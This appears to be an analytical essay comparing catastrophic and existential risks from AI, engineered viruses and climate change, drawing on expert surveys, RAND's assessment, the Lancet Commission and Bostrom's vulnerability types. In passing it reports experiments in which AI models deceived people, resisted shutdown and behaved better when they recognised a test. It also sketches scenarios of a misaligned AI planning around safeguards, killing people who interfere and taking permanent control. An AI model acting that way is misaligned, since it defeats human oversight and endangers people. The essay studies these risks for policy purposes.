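| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Published AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 10% |
| Existential-risk and AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 50% |

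Some of this increase arises because the last three rows cover a broader event, and some because AI advanced between 2022 and 2026. But the people who chose to spend an evening or a career on the subject gave the highest numbers. They may have chosen it because they understood the danger, or they may hear mainly from others who agree with them, and the surveys can't separate these explanations.

Other surveys use a much lower threshold for harm. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts surveyed by the MIT AI Risk Initiative put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years at 10% if nobody adds more safeguards. Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed over a million people or cost over $100 billion. Killing 10% of humanity would mean about 800 times as many deaths, and a single large hurricane can cost $100 billion.

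#### AI and biological risk

For a study released in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how AI might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI systems could match a team of expert virologists on a written test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of the experts expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by the time the study came out. The experts thought safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders would together bring the risk back down to about 0.4%.

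The fivefold increase is probably too large for the AI systems of 2025. The experts tied it to a written test, and the randomised trial that summer found that AI gave novices little measurable help with laboratory work. But the starting figure of 0.3% may be too low. If research or vaccine work did cause the 1977 influenza epidemic, at least one such epidemic has occurred in about fifty years, which suggests a rate nearer 2% a year. A single case is very weak evidence for any particular rate, but few forecasts in this field can draw on even one real event of the right kind.

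### What the public fears

RAND's *U.S. Adults’ Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards* covers harms from AI, asteroid and comet impacts, severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Unlike the tournament's risk questions, it includes climate change alongside AI and pandemics.

When Americans have to choose one threat to humanity, they tend to choose nuclear war. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans More Concerned about Threats at Home Than Abroad* reports that more people named nuclear war as their greatest concern than any of the other four options (climate change, a pandemic, AI and an asteroid). In a 2023 poll about the most likely cause of human extinction, about 42% of Americans chose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI.

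People sound much more worried about AI when a question asks only about AI. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults in October 2025, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. AI had improved a lot since 2023, but the two results are compatible even if opinions didn't change. A person can think that AI will probably destroy humanity and that nuclear war will probably do so first. A ranking is better evidence of what people want their government to deal with first, although it doesn't show how much they would pay.

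A common explanation for such rankings is that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues developed a fuller version in the 1970s and 1980s by asking people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power. They found that the ratings depended largely on how new and poorly understood a hazard seemed and how much people dreaded it. People most dreaded hazards that they could not control and that could kill many at once. Expected deaths mattered much less to the public than to professional risk assessors.

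Dread explains the polls better than novelty alone. Nuclear weapons are more than 80 years old and still come first, while AI, the newest danger on the lists, came last in 2023. A nuclear war would be sudden, and almost nobody could escape its effects. Warming is slow, and most people survived COVID-19, which may be why a pandemic seems less frightening than its death toll would suggest. Slovic's group also found that people accept more risk from things they choose and benefit from. In the YouGov survey, 85% of those who had used AI chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, so many people evidently use AI despite fearing it.

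### Whether the numbers mean anything

Forecasters usually show their skill over many forecasts. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, about three should happen. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way, because extinction can happen only once. Under a common scoring rule, a forecaster's penalty is the square of the difference between their probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If humanity survives, the penalty is 0.0009 for a forecast of 3% and about 0.00001 for one of 0.38%, a difference too small to show who was right.

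With so little feedback, estimates can vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the probability of "doom" from AI, ranging from below 0.01% for the AI scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It also notes that people mean different things by "doom", including extinction and permanent disempowerment. According to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but also said that nobody knows how to estimate it.

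Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable, and compares claims that are not to religious arguments. She is right that a bare percentage can't be disproved, but the argument behind it often can be, at least in part. For example, experiments could have shown that AI models never deceive anyone unless instructed to, but they showed that models sometimes do.

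Two writers who have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental disaster make a similar criticism from outside the field in a 2026 Breakthrough Journal essay. They want people to examine the route to each catastrophe and the assumptions behind precise-looking numbers. For example, they ask of RAND's extinction study why an AI system that could secretly take over enough industry to heat the planet could not also build more warheads. A single overall probability would have hidden that weakness. They also think that talk of extinction distracts from dangers that would kill hundreds of millions.

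Forecasters can partly meet this criticism by asking narrower questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts see a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. If progress is rapid, anyone will be able to check this forecast in 2040, and it bears on the argument that AI could gradually weaken people's influence over their governments. But such a change would fall far short of a permanent loss of control, and no forecast for 2040 can test that last part of the argument.

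The usual defence of rough estimates is that decisions need them. A government that spends nothing on a threat is acting as if the probability were close to zero, whether or not it names a number. Suppose that a safeguard costs $8 billion a year and would halve the risk of an event that kills 800 million people, and that the government is willing to pay $1 million to save a life. The safeguard is worth buying if the yearly probability is above

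$8 billion ÷ (0.5 × 800 million × $1 million) = 0.002%,

or 1 in 50,000. Spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, the tournament's medians for an AI catastrophe come to about 1 in 3,600 a year for superforecasters and 1 in 610 for experts. Both groups should therefore buy the safeguard, despite all their disagreement. If it would reduce the risk by only 1%, the required probability rises to 1 in 1,000, and only the experts should buy it.

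A reader of Hanania's article says that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies. People can also agree on a policy without agreeing on a number. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This reasoning has a limit, because how much a safeguard helps can matter as much as the size of the risk and is often just as uncertain.

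Another of Hanania's readers warns against using low forecasts to argue against regulation. Some forecasters may give a low number because they expect governments to restrict dangerous AI in time. If governments then used that number as a reason to do nothing, one of the assumptions behind it would be false.

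## Assessments that rank the threats together

A government with one budget for disasters has to weigh the threats against one another, but separate forecasts are little help if they use different definitions. A few studies have put several threats on a common scale. RAND compared six dangers for the United States government in 2024, and the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health compared 17 in October 2026. The economists Ilan Noy and Tomáš Uher ranked four in a smaller study. The results differ, largely because the studies used different measures of harm and different boundaries between the threats.

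### RAND's assessment for the United States government

The 2022 act required RAND's researchers to look 30 years ahead. Their report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), summarises the worst consequences of each threat, its likelihood and the quality of the evidence. The table gives the findings on AI, climate change and pandemics.

| Danger | Most significant consequences | Likelihood | Evidence |
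|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Amplifies other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics; could destabilise governments and economies or disempower people | Deeply uncertain, and dependent on human decisions | Few observations and little rigorous modelling |
| Climate change | Death, disruption and damage to ecosystems; slower economic growth | 2°C of warming is likely; more than 4°C has a chance below 1% | Robust for temperatures in the near term, weaker for later decades and tipping points |
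| Pandemics | Death and illness; economic and social disruption | Human behaviour makes them more likely, while science could make them less severe | Strong for an increase in natural pandemics, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered pathogens |

Willis and colleagues do not give the threats an overall score. They estimate likelihoods only where they consider it feasible, and one part of their report is titled "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities". Their findings show how hard it would be to estimate a likelihood for every threat. Geologists can work out from old deposits that a supereruption, the largest kind of volcanic eruption, happens about once in 15,000 years. Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%, and political leaders can change the true chance within days. The likelihood of an AI catastrophe also depends on decisions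 that developers and governments have yet to make.

RAND was cautious and left probabilities out of the table, so someone who has to divide money between AI safety and vaccine research can't tell which needs more without guessing those probabilities.

In their summary of consequences, Willis and colleagues mention human extinction only for nuclear war and large asteroids. The worst outcome they list for AI is that people lose power. That would not count as an existential risk under the act's definition, which Pielke quotes, but it would under Bostrom's. Two officials who agree about everything AI might do could therefore still disagree about whether it is an existential risk.

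Willis and colleagues expect the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay constant or fall over the next decade, and the other four risks to rise because of human activity. They are too uncertain to say how much the risk from AI will rise.

#### Evidence and geographic extent

The RAND team also plotted the threats as ovals on a chart, with the quality of the evidence on one axis and the geographic extent of the damage, from regional to global, on the other. The team describes the placement as qualitative and the ovals as examples.

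The chart separates several cases that the table combines. Intentional pandemics, including those that use synthetic biology, are in a separate oval from natural pandemics. Unaligned artificial general intelligence, meaning a misaligned system with broad abilities at or above the human level, is separate from AI's effects on existing risks. Crossing global climate thresholds is separate from the storms and floods that warming makes worse.

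These distinctions matter most for pandemics, because the strong evidence in the table concerns natural outbreaks, while the evidence about engineered viruses is about as thin as the evidence about AI. The evidence about climate thresholds falls in between, because scientists can measure early warming and ecological damage but are much less sure where the tipping points are.

A threat's geographic extent is a poor guide to how many people it kills. The influenza of 1977 spread around the world and killed perhaps 700,000 people, while the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions in one country. A danger near the global end of RAND's chart can therefore do less harm than a regional one.

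A threat may be very dangerous even if the evidence about it is weak. Willis and colleagues recommend that governments make detailed plans where the evidence is adequate and fund research where it is not. This is sensible for asteroids, since astronomers can keep looking and will probably find a large one decades before it hits. It is riskier for AI, because there may be no convincing evidence of a catastrophe until it happens. Willis and colleagues partly address this problem by recommending that governments adapt their plans to uncertainties that research can't resolve.

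Their judgement on AI is also two years old. Since then, experiments have shown models deceiving people and resisting shutdown, and hundreds of agents have attacked Hugging Face. There is now much more evidence about the early steps of the AI argument, but still none of a lasting loss of control.

### Noy and Uher's ranking

Noy and Uher's *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* (2022) ranks AI above pandemics, solar flares and supervolcanoes. It leaves out climate change, so its ranking doesn't show whether AI or warming is the greater threat.

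Supervolcanoes are a useful comparison because their frequency is fairly well known. Willis and colleagues put the yearly chance of a supereruption at 0.0067%. Over the 75 years from 2025 to 2100, that comes to

1 − (1 − 0.000067)⁷⁵ ≈ 0.5%.

The chance of a supereruption is slightly higher than the superforecasters' estimate for AI-caused extinction, which was about 0.4%. But a supereruption would probably leave most of humanity alive. People with stone tools survived the last one, which occurred in New Zealand roughly 25,000 years ago. It is therefore reasonable to rank AI higher even if its worst outcome is no more likely than an eruption. This ranking, however, compares a frequency that geologists have measured with a probability that forecasters have guessed, so it depends on how accurate the guess is.

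### The Lancet Commission

The medical journal *The Lancet* set up its commission in December 2022. Natalia Kanem, a former head of the United Nations Population Fund, led it with Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle. The commission's 35 members presented their findings in Berlin on 11 October 2026.

HealthStat.gr's *Αυτές είναι οι μεγαλύτερες απειλές για τη Δημόσια Υγεία* (2026) gives the three conditions for calling a threat catastrophic. The threat had to be capable of causing the loss of at least a billion disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) by 2100, there had to be enough data to model it, and governments had to have real scope to reduce it. The commission examined hundreds of possible threats, and 17 qualified. COVID-19 caused the loss of about 500 million DALYs, so the threshold equals about two such pandemics over 75 years.

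High blood pressure, smoking and low educational attainment qualified along with nuclear war. Anderson's *Is The World Ending?* (2026) reports that Kanem called the definition "deliberately inclusive". Smoking kills too slowly to meet any definition of a catastrophe that requires a sudden event, but the commission was looking for the largest health losses that policy could prevent.

The commission measured what it called amenable DALYs, which World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* defines as the difference between the plausible best and worst scenarios for each threat. A disease that causes 5 billion DALYs in both scenarios scores zero, while one that causes 1 billion in the best scenario and 4 billion in the worst scores 3 billion, even though it does less harm in both. The measure is a guide to where action could help most, so it can give a low score to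 a terrible threat that nobody knows how to reduce.

The Tribune's *Limiting warming to 1.8°C could prevent loss of 1.89 billion years* (2026) gives the results for AI, nuclear war and climate change. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) gives the figure for obesity, which includes poor diet and lack of exercise.

| Threat | Avoidable DALYs, 2025–2100 | Number of COVID-19 pandemics |
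|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 billion | 46 |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 billion | 21 |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 billion | 19 |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion | 4 |

CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* describes the AI total as about the same as the totals for obesity and natural pandemics. This is wrong for obesity, whose total is more than twice as large.

The commission expects disease and injury of every kind to cost 246 billion DALYs by 2100. The figures for separate threats can't be added up to find their combined share of this, because the same person can suffer from several of them. Air pollution, for instance, is listed separately but also contributes to the climate total.

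The commissioners arranged the threats in a pyramid. They put malicious AI and nuclear conflict at the top, as the only two they thought could cause extinction by 2100, and the other 15 below. Obesity is therefore lower than AI, although obesity's total is larger. An accompanying editorial in *The Lancet* denied that the aim was to rank threats. But the launch event advertised "A New Framework for Prioritizing Action", and it is hard to prioritise without putting some threats ahead of others.

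#### The figure for AI

Anderson reports that the commission relied on the superforecasters and specialists in the 2022 tournament for its probabilities. The AI total accounts for both the size of the harm and its probability, according to the Tribune.

Press accounts give these ingredients without the formula that combines them. One simple calculation does reproduce the total. Suppose that the best scenario has the superforecasters' 0.4% chance of extinction, the worst has the specialists' 3%, and each death costs 50 years of healthy life. With 8 billion people, the difference is

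(3% − 0.4%) × 8 billion × 50 = 10.4 billion DALYs.

The match may be a coincidence, since many other combinations give the same result, including a 26% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. The calculation is more useful for showing how strongly the result depends on whose forecast is used. Counting extinction alone, a 0.4% chance gives an expected loss of 1.6 billion DALYs, and a 3% chance gives 12 billion. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers 10% too low for the next decade alone, and even that would give 40 billion, well above the figure for obesity.

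The commission acknowledged a "wide divergence" between forecasters and noted that no malicious AI event on a global scale had yet occurred. The tournament was also four years old when the commission reported, and its participants had underestimated how fast AI would improve. The figure of 10.4 billion is therefore much less precise than it looks. Obesity's total also depends on assumptions about the future, but doctors have measured the health effects of excess weight in very large numbers of people.

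AI may not meet the commission's condition about data. The commissioners left out mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, because nobody has made it and they thought it too early to quantify the danger. Nobody has made an AI system that can exterminate humanity either, but the commissioners seem to have included AI because forecasters had already produced numbers for it. That is a practical reason, but it means that a new danger can be missing from the list because few people have studied it.

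They also left out supervolcanoes and asteroids, judging them too unlikely to matter before 2100. At a 0.5% chance, a supereruption would have to cause 200 billion DALYs for its expected harm to reach one billion. That is equivalent to killing 4 billion people, half of humanity, with 50 years of life lost per death, so the omission makes sense on this measure.

#### What a DALY leaves out

The commission calculates that preventing nuclear conflict would avert 133 million deaths and 9.35 billion DALYs, or about 70 DALYs per death. Most people alive today have fewer than 70 years left, so the commission probably counted a lot of illness and injury among survivors, or assumed that many of the dead would be young children, who are especially vulnerable in a famine.

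The 133 million deaths are an average over many possible futures, most of which contain no nuclear war. At the same 70 DALYs per death, the AI figure would correspond to about 150 million deaths, which is also an average and not a forecast of the actual toll.

DALYs also leave out people who are never born. If humanity died out in 2060, a count of DALYs would include the healthy years lost by people alive at the time, but nothing for the generations that would have followed. Many philosophers who write about existential risk consider those generations the main reason to worry about extinction. The measure can even treat a smaller future population as a benefit. Dockrill explains that better education reduces the burden of disease partly by slowing population growth, since fewer people fall ill in a smaller population.

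Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) are a reasonable measure for a health commission. They are a poor measure of loss of control, the outcome that most worries people who study misaligned AI, because a loss of control that killed nobody would add almost nothing to the total.

#### The figure for climate change

The climate total compares warming of about 1.8°C with warming of 4.4°C, the IPCC's central estimates for the end of the century under a low-emissions pathway and under its most extreme one. The higher figure is well above the 2.8°C that UNEP projects under current policies.

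If health losses rise in proportion to warming, the gap between 1.8°C and 2.8°C would cost

1.89 × (2.8 − 1.8) ÷ (4.4 − 1.8) ≈ 0.73 billion DALYs.

By this calculation, climate change would fall short of the one-billion threshold and drop off the list. Heat deaths probably increase faster than temperature, which would make the figure even lower.

However, the commission thinks its climate estimate may be too low for other reasons. The total covers causes such as extreme heat and air pollution, but does not yet include how warming could intensify other threats, such as migration. The count also stops at 2100, although losses would keep growing after that. If emissions stayed high until then, much of the harm would fall on people whose illnesses the commission does not count.

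The climate figure also appears to leave out the small chance of a collapse, which is nearly all that the AI figure contains. If warming had a 1% chance of causing a breakdown that killed half of humanity, this alone would add

1% × 4 billion × 50 = 2 billion DALYs,

more than the whole published total. The 1% is only an illustration, and nobody has good evidence for any particular number. But a fair comparison would either include unlikely disasters for both threats or leave them out for both.

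### Where AI-made viruses belong

The commission's category of malicious AI covers both deliberate misuse and loss of control to an unaligned system, which it lists as "the final pathway". Common Dreams quotes the report's examples of misuse, which include designing bioweapons and attacking hospitals and banks with ransomware. A misaligned system needs no malicious user, so the total of 10.4 billion combines two quite different problems. Better customer screening could stop some malicious users, but it would not correct a system that had learned the wrong goals.

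The commission's list has no separate category for engineered viruses. A virus designed with AI falls under malicious AI. The pandemic category covers only natural outbreaks, so a virus engineered without AI seems to fit none of the categories. RAND's table puts natural and engineered viruses together under pandemics, whether or not AI helped make them, but it also lists making pandemics worse as one of the main consequences of AI.

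These choices can change the order. The commission's total for AI exceeds its total for nuclear war by only 1.05 billion DALYs. If a little over a tenth of the AI total comes from AI-designed viruses, moving that share to the pandemic category would put nuclear war ahead of AI. AI and nuclear war overlap in a similar way, because the commission lists AI's use of nuclear weapons as one way a nuclear conflict could begin.

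The tournament's forecasts also give a rough estimate for engineered viruses, again with 50 DALYs per death and assuming that a catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly 10% of humanity, the minimum under the tournament's definition. The superforecasters' medians give an average loss of about 0.4 billion DALYs by 2100, which is below the commission's threshold. The experts' medians give about 5 billion, which is well above it. Only a few biological specialists answered those questions, so even the larger figure is weak evidence that the threat belongs on the list.

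### An example in which the order reverses

AI and climate change can switch places in a ranking even when the facts stay the same. Suppose that AI has a 2.6% chance of killing all 8 billion people by 2100, a loss of 400 billion DALYs, and otherwise does no harm, while climate change is certain to cause a loss of 1.89 billion DALYs and cannot cause extinction. Both assumptions are much too simple, but they are consistent with the commission's totals.

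| Measure | AI | Climate change | Greater threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 10.4 billion DALYs | 1.89 billion DALYs | AI |
| Most likely loss | None | 1.89 billion DALYs | Climate change |
| Chance of losing at least 1 billion DALYs | 2.6% | 100% | Climate change |
| Chance of extinction | 2.6% | 0% | AI |

Climate change does more harm than AI in 97.4% of possible futures, but AI does more harm on average because its worst case is about 200 times as large. A health ministry deciding how many hospital beds it will need should plan mainly for the likely losses, while a government that wants to make sure humanity survives should care most about the last row.

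The ranking can also reverse when the measure stays the same. Using the superforecasters' 0.4% chance of extinction lowers the average loss from AI to 1.6 billion DALYs, and climate change moves ahead. Replacing the 4.4°C scenario with UNEP's 2.8°C lowers the climate loss to 0.73 billion, which puts AI first again.

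## Features the threats share and features that separate them

Two threats with the same expected death toll may need very different policies, depending on how the harm starts and spreads. For example, a tax can reduce carbon emissions but would not deter a terrorist from releasing an engineered virus. Isolating patients, which can stop an epidemic, does nothing about a misaligned AI. The table compares the three threats on seven features.

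| Feature | Carbon emissions | Engineered viruses | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes the harm | Billions of people, through ordinary activities | Possibly one laboratory or attacker | A few developers, and perhaps later their systems |
| Intent | None | None in an accident, deliberate in an attack | None by the developers, though a system might act against people deliberately |
| Speed | Decades to centuries | Weeks to months | Unknown, from days to decades |
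| Warning time | Decades, and warming has already begun | Days or weeks after the first cases | Possibly years of smaller incidents, possibly none |
| Reversibility | Very slow, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries | Possible early in an outbreak, difficult once the virus is widespread | Possible while people can still switch the systems off |
| Reaction to countermeasures | None | The virus evolves, and an attacker can plan before releasing it | A capable system could plan around them |
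| Recovery | Likely, but in a worse climate | Likely if enough people and skills survive | Likely after limited damage, impossible after a permanent loss of control |

An epidemic can grow much faster than emissions warm the planet. If each infected person infects three others and each round takes five days, one case leads to more than a million new cases in the thirteenth round, after 65 days. In the same 65 days, emissions at the 2026 rate add about 0.003°C of warming. But health officials who act late can still end an epidemic by isolating patients, while the extra warming from acting late on emissions lasts for centuries.

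AI differs most from the other two threats in how it could react to countermeasures. Rising seas do not adapt to a sea wall. A virus can evolve to escape a vaccine, but only because variants that happen to escape it spread further. An attacker can plan, but has little control over a virus after releasing it. A capable AI system could keep planning for as long as it ran, and in experiments some models have already behaved better when they recognised a test. This makes a safeguard's record harder to interpret. Two years without an incident could mean that the safeguard works, or that no system has yet had both the ability and a reason to get around it.

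### Private benefits and shared risks

All three threats come at least partly from activities that benefit the people who pursue them and put others at risk. Drivers and factory owners get energy from burning fossil fuels, and the resulting warming affects everyone. Virologists get publications, grants and sometimes knowledge that saves lives, while most victims of an escaped virus would be strangers to them. AI developers get revenue and influence, and a loss of control over their systems would affect people who never bought their products.

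Carbon emissions are the standard example of an externality. Suppose that each of 20 identical countries can save $50 by burning fuel that emits a tonne of carbon dioxide, and that each tonne causes $200 of damage, shared equally among them. A country that burns the fuel saves $50 and suffers $10 of the damage, so it gains $40 whatever the others do. If all 20 burn it, each saves $50 and suffers $200 of damage, so each ends up $150 worse off. A charge of $190 a tonne, equal to the damage to the other 19 countries, would remove the incentive to burn the fuel.

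The same remedy is much harder to apply to risky virus research, because researchers disagree about how large the charge should be. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates imply that each year of work in one laboratory would cause 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths on average. If each life is valued at $1 million, the charge would be between $2 billion and $1.4 trillion a year, which would end the research. Fouchier's estimate would put the charge close to zero.

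Making laboratories pay after an accident would not solve this, since no laboratory could pay for a pandemic. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, suggest using insurance to make people who take risks bear the expected cost of accidents. An insurer could require safer equipment and charge careless laboratories more, but it too would go bankrupt in a severe pandemic unless a government backed it. The externality analysis fails almost completely for a deliberate attack, because the attacker wants the harm. Charging for it would be useless even if anyone could collect the money.

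The analysis fits competition between AI companies better than the personal incentives of their developers. The owners of a coal plant can expect most of the damage from its emissions to fall on other people, many of them far away or not yet born. The head of an AI company would probably die in an AI catastrophe along with everyone else. A selfish person who believed the risk was high would therefore have a strong reason to stop, unless a competitor would build the same system anyway. Many developers continue because they think the risk is small or that they will handle it better than their competitors. If either belief is mistaken, a tax would not correct it.

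AI risk also has no unit comparable to a tonne of carbon dioxide. A tonne causes about the same warming wherever it is emitted, but two AI systems trained with the same computing power can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Governments could tax computing power, but the tax would charge a weather forecaster and a reckless AI developer at the same rate. An ordinary carbon price can cover the emissions from the electricity that data centres use.

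All three activities also benefit outsiders. Cheap energy has helped poor countries grow, virus research has led to vaccines, and people who never pay for an AI system could benefit from a medicine it helped discover. A policy that counted only the risks to outsiders would restrict these activities too much.

### Many small contributions or one actor

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) classifies technological dangers by how many people it takes to cause a disaster and what would lead them to do it. Bostrom considers the possibility that some future technology will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless governments become much better at policing people and cooperating with one another. He counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15% of humanity dies or world economic output falls by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether such a technology exists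 but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none does.

He describes four types of vulnerability:

- **Type-1:** a technology is so destructive and easy to use that a few people with unusual motives are likely to cause devastation.
- **Type-2a:** powerful actors can each cause devastation and have incentives to take actions that could do so.
- **Type-2b:** a great many people have incentives to do slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation.
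- **Type-0:** a technology carries a hidden risk, and people cause devastation by accident when they discover it.

Carbon emissions have the structure of Type-2b, but Bostrom doesn't claim that actual warming is severe enough to qualify. His example is an imaginary world where the climate is several times more sensitive and warms by 15°C or 20°C. He suggests that the example might also require that people cannot cool the planet artificially.

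A deliberately released virus is closest to Type-1. Bostrom imagines a world in which five semi-skilled people, working for a year, could produce a biological agent that kills billions. He thinks civilisation would probably not last more than a few years there, because groups such as Aum Shinrikyo have wanted weapons of this kind. The danger depends heavily on how many people have the ability. If one capable person in a million would release such a virus, the chance that at least one person does so is about 3% when 30,000 people have the skill and 95% when 3 million do.

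The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical that small groups are gaining this kind of power. In a reply, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has not seen a data series showing such a trend for guns, germs, computer hacking or any similar harm. He also warns against designing policy around very unlikely extreme cases. His first point is fair, and the trial in which AI gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory supports it. But biological attacks are so rare that a data series might not show the trend until after a disaster.

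Hanson's warning about policy seems stronger. Bostrom argues that general protection against Type-1 technologies would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world. A government with that power could become a permanent dictatorship, which might itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom also lists narrower measures against biological risks, such as background checks on laboratory staff and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. These would reduce the danger considerably while restricting freedom much less.

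The difference between Type-1 and Type-2b also affects how much partial cooperation achieves. If 19 of 20 equal emitters stop, only 5% of the emissions remain. If 19 of 20 laboratories stop making dangerous viruses, the last one can still start a pandemic that infects the world. In a 2016 paper, Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem, which they called the unilateralist's curse. If ten laboratories consider the same dangerous experiment and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

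1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

#### Where misaligned AI fits

Type-2a seems the best fit for companies that race to build powerful AI. Bostrom's closest example is a hypothetical version of the first nuclear test, in which the scientists find a 1% chance that the bomb will ignite the atmosphere and need ten more years to settle the question. They might test it anyway, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. None of them wants to destroy the world, but competition gives them a reason to risk everyone's lives. AI companies that fear their competitors are in a similar position.

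Bostrom reserves Type-0 for cases where people would go ahead even if they could coordinate, because they wrongly think the benefits exceed the costs. Distinguishing Type-0 from Type-2a requires knowing what AI developers would do if they could trust one another to stop. The news agency ANI reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both said in September 2026 that developers need to pace frontier development. This suggests that competition is making them move faster than they would like, which fits Type-2a, although they give up little by saying so. ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown isn't necessary. If he is wrong, coordination alone would not help, and Meta's case would be closer to Type-0.

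Other versions of the AI threat fit the remaining two types. If anyone could download a system capable of taking over and give it a destructive goal, the danger would be Type-1. The gradual loss of influence described in *Gradual Disempowerment* fits Type-2b, since each company replaces a few workers and no single company causes the result. An agreement among a few developers could reduce the danger from a race, but it would do much less about a million businesses that each decide to use AI because it is cheap.

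Bostrom's types also describe only how a disaster begins. Bostrom meant them for technologies that people use, but a misaligned AI system might become an actor itself. If it did, people's ability to control it would matter more than their reasons for building it.

### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors divide the defences against extinction into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets humanity survive and rebuild. If c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g the chance that it then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe then causes extinction, the overall chance of extinction is

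p = c × g × e.

Suppose that c is 20%, g is 50% and e is 1%, so that p is 0.1%. Reducing c by ten percentage points would halve p, and so would reducing e by half a point. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise governments to look for the layer where they can most easily halve the chance of failure. Each layer becomes harder to improve as spending on it rises, so a large budget should usually cover all three.

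Prevention has already partly failed for carbon emissions, though every tonne avoided still prevents some warming. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish commons risks, where people know about the damage but continue anyway, from latent risks, where they don't know about it. Warming is now mostly a commons risk, but it could still be latent if the climate turns out to be much more sensitive than scientists expect. The response layer consists of flood defences, new crops, trade and food aid. Resilience is probably the strongest layer, since people could live in many parts of a much warmer world, but it would be weaker if another disaster happened at the same time.

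Under Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' classification, an engineered pandemic started by terrorists is malicious in origin and cascading in its spread. It needs many rounds of infection to become global, so health officials have many chances to slow it. To cause extinction, it would also have to reach isolated people, such as submarine crews.

*No Place to Hide?* reviews which parts of the world could best withstand seven kinds of catastrophe, including pandemics. It finds that isolation, self-sufficiency in food and good government help most often. Australia does well against the widest range of catastrophes, but nowhere is safe from all seven. Some of these advantages conflict. An island that closes its ports may keep out a virus but then run short of medicines or spare parts.

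For AI, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider a system that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its goals. They classify the origin of this catastrophe as "unseen", meaning that a small group causes harm it did not foresee. That was reasonable in 2020, but developers have since signed warnings about extinction, so the category for accidents, in which people foresee a danger and fail to prevent it, now fits better.

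The response layer may be weak for AI because the damage in this scenario grows in one or two very large steps, which leaves few opportunities to intervene. Resilience may be weak too, because a system trying to kill everyone could anticipate survivors' plans and search for them. An isolated island protects people well against a virus that spreads by contact, but it would protect them much less against a system that could search for them.

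An AI system capable enough to defeat the first two layers would probably be good at defeating the third, so g and e could be far higher for AI than for a virus. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how the layers affect one another. They also covered only extinction, so a permanent loss of control that people survived would not count as a failure of the third layer.

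*Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, also finds it unclear how plausible many human-made threats are as causes of extinction, although it strongly supports efforts to prevent them. The third layer may therefore be fairly strong against nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage, though people would still die if the first two layers failed.

#### Response and recovery in RAND's assessment

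In RAND's 2024 assessment, Willis and colleagues list ways to reduce each danger, including several that could prevent or interrupt an AI disaster. Developers could build safer systems or pause development until safety rules are in place. People could keep control of high-risk decisions, monitor systems in use, and retain the ability to modify them or restore earlier versions.

However, they write that the response and recovery category is "not applicable" to AI because the possible pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. For climate change, they recommend expanding the measures that countries already use. For pandemics, they list faster development of drugs and vaccines and better communication.

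This is an important gap, but "not applicable" may be too strong. A hospital can keep paper records in case its computers fail, and an electricity company can practise running its grid by hand. Such plans would help after many kinds of AI failure, even if nobody knew in advance which one would happen. They would not reverse a permanent loss of control, so most of the effort against a takeover has to go into preventing it or stopping it early.

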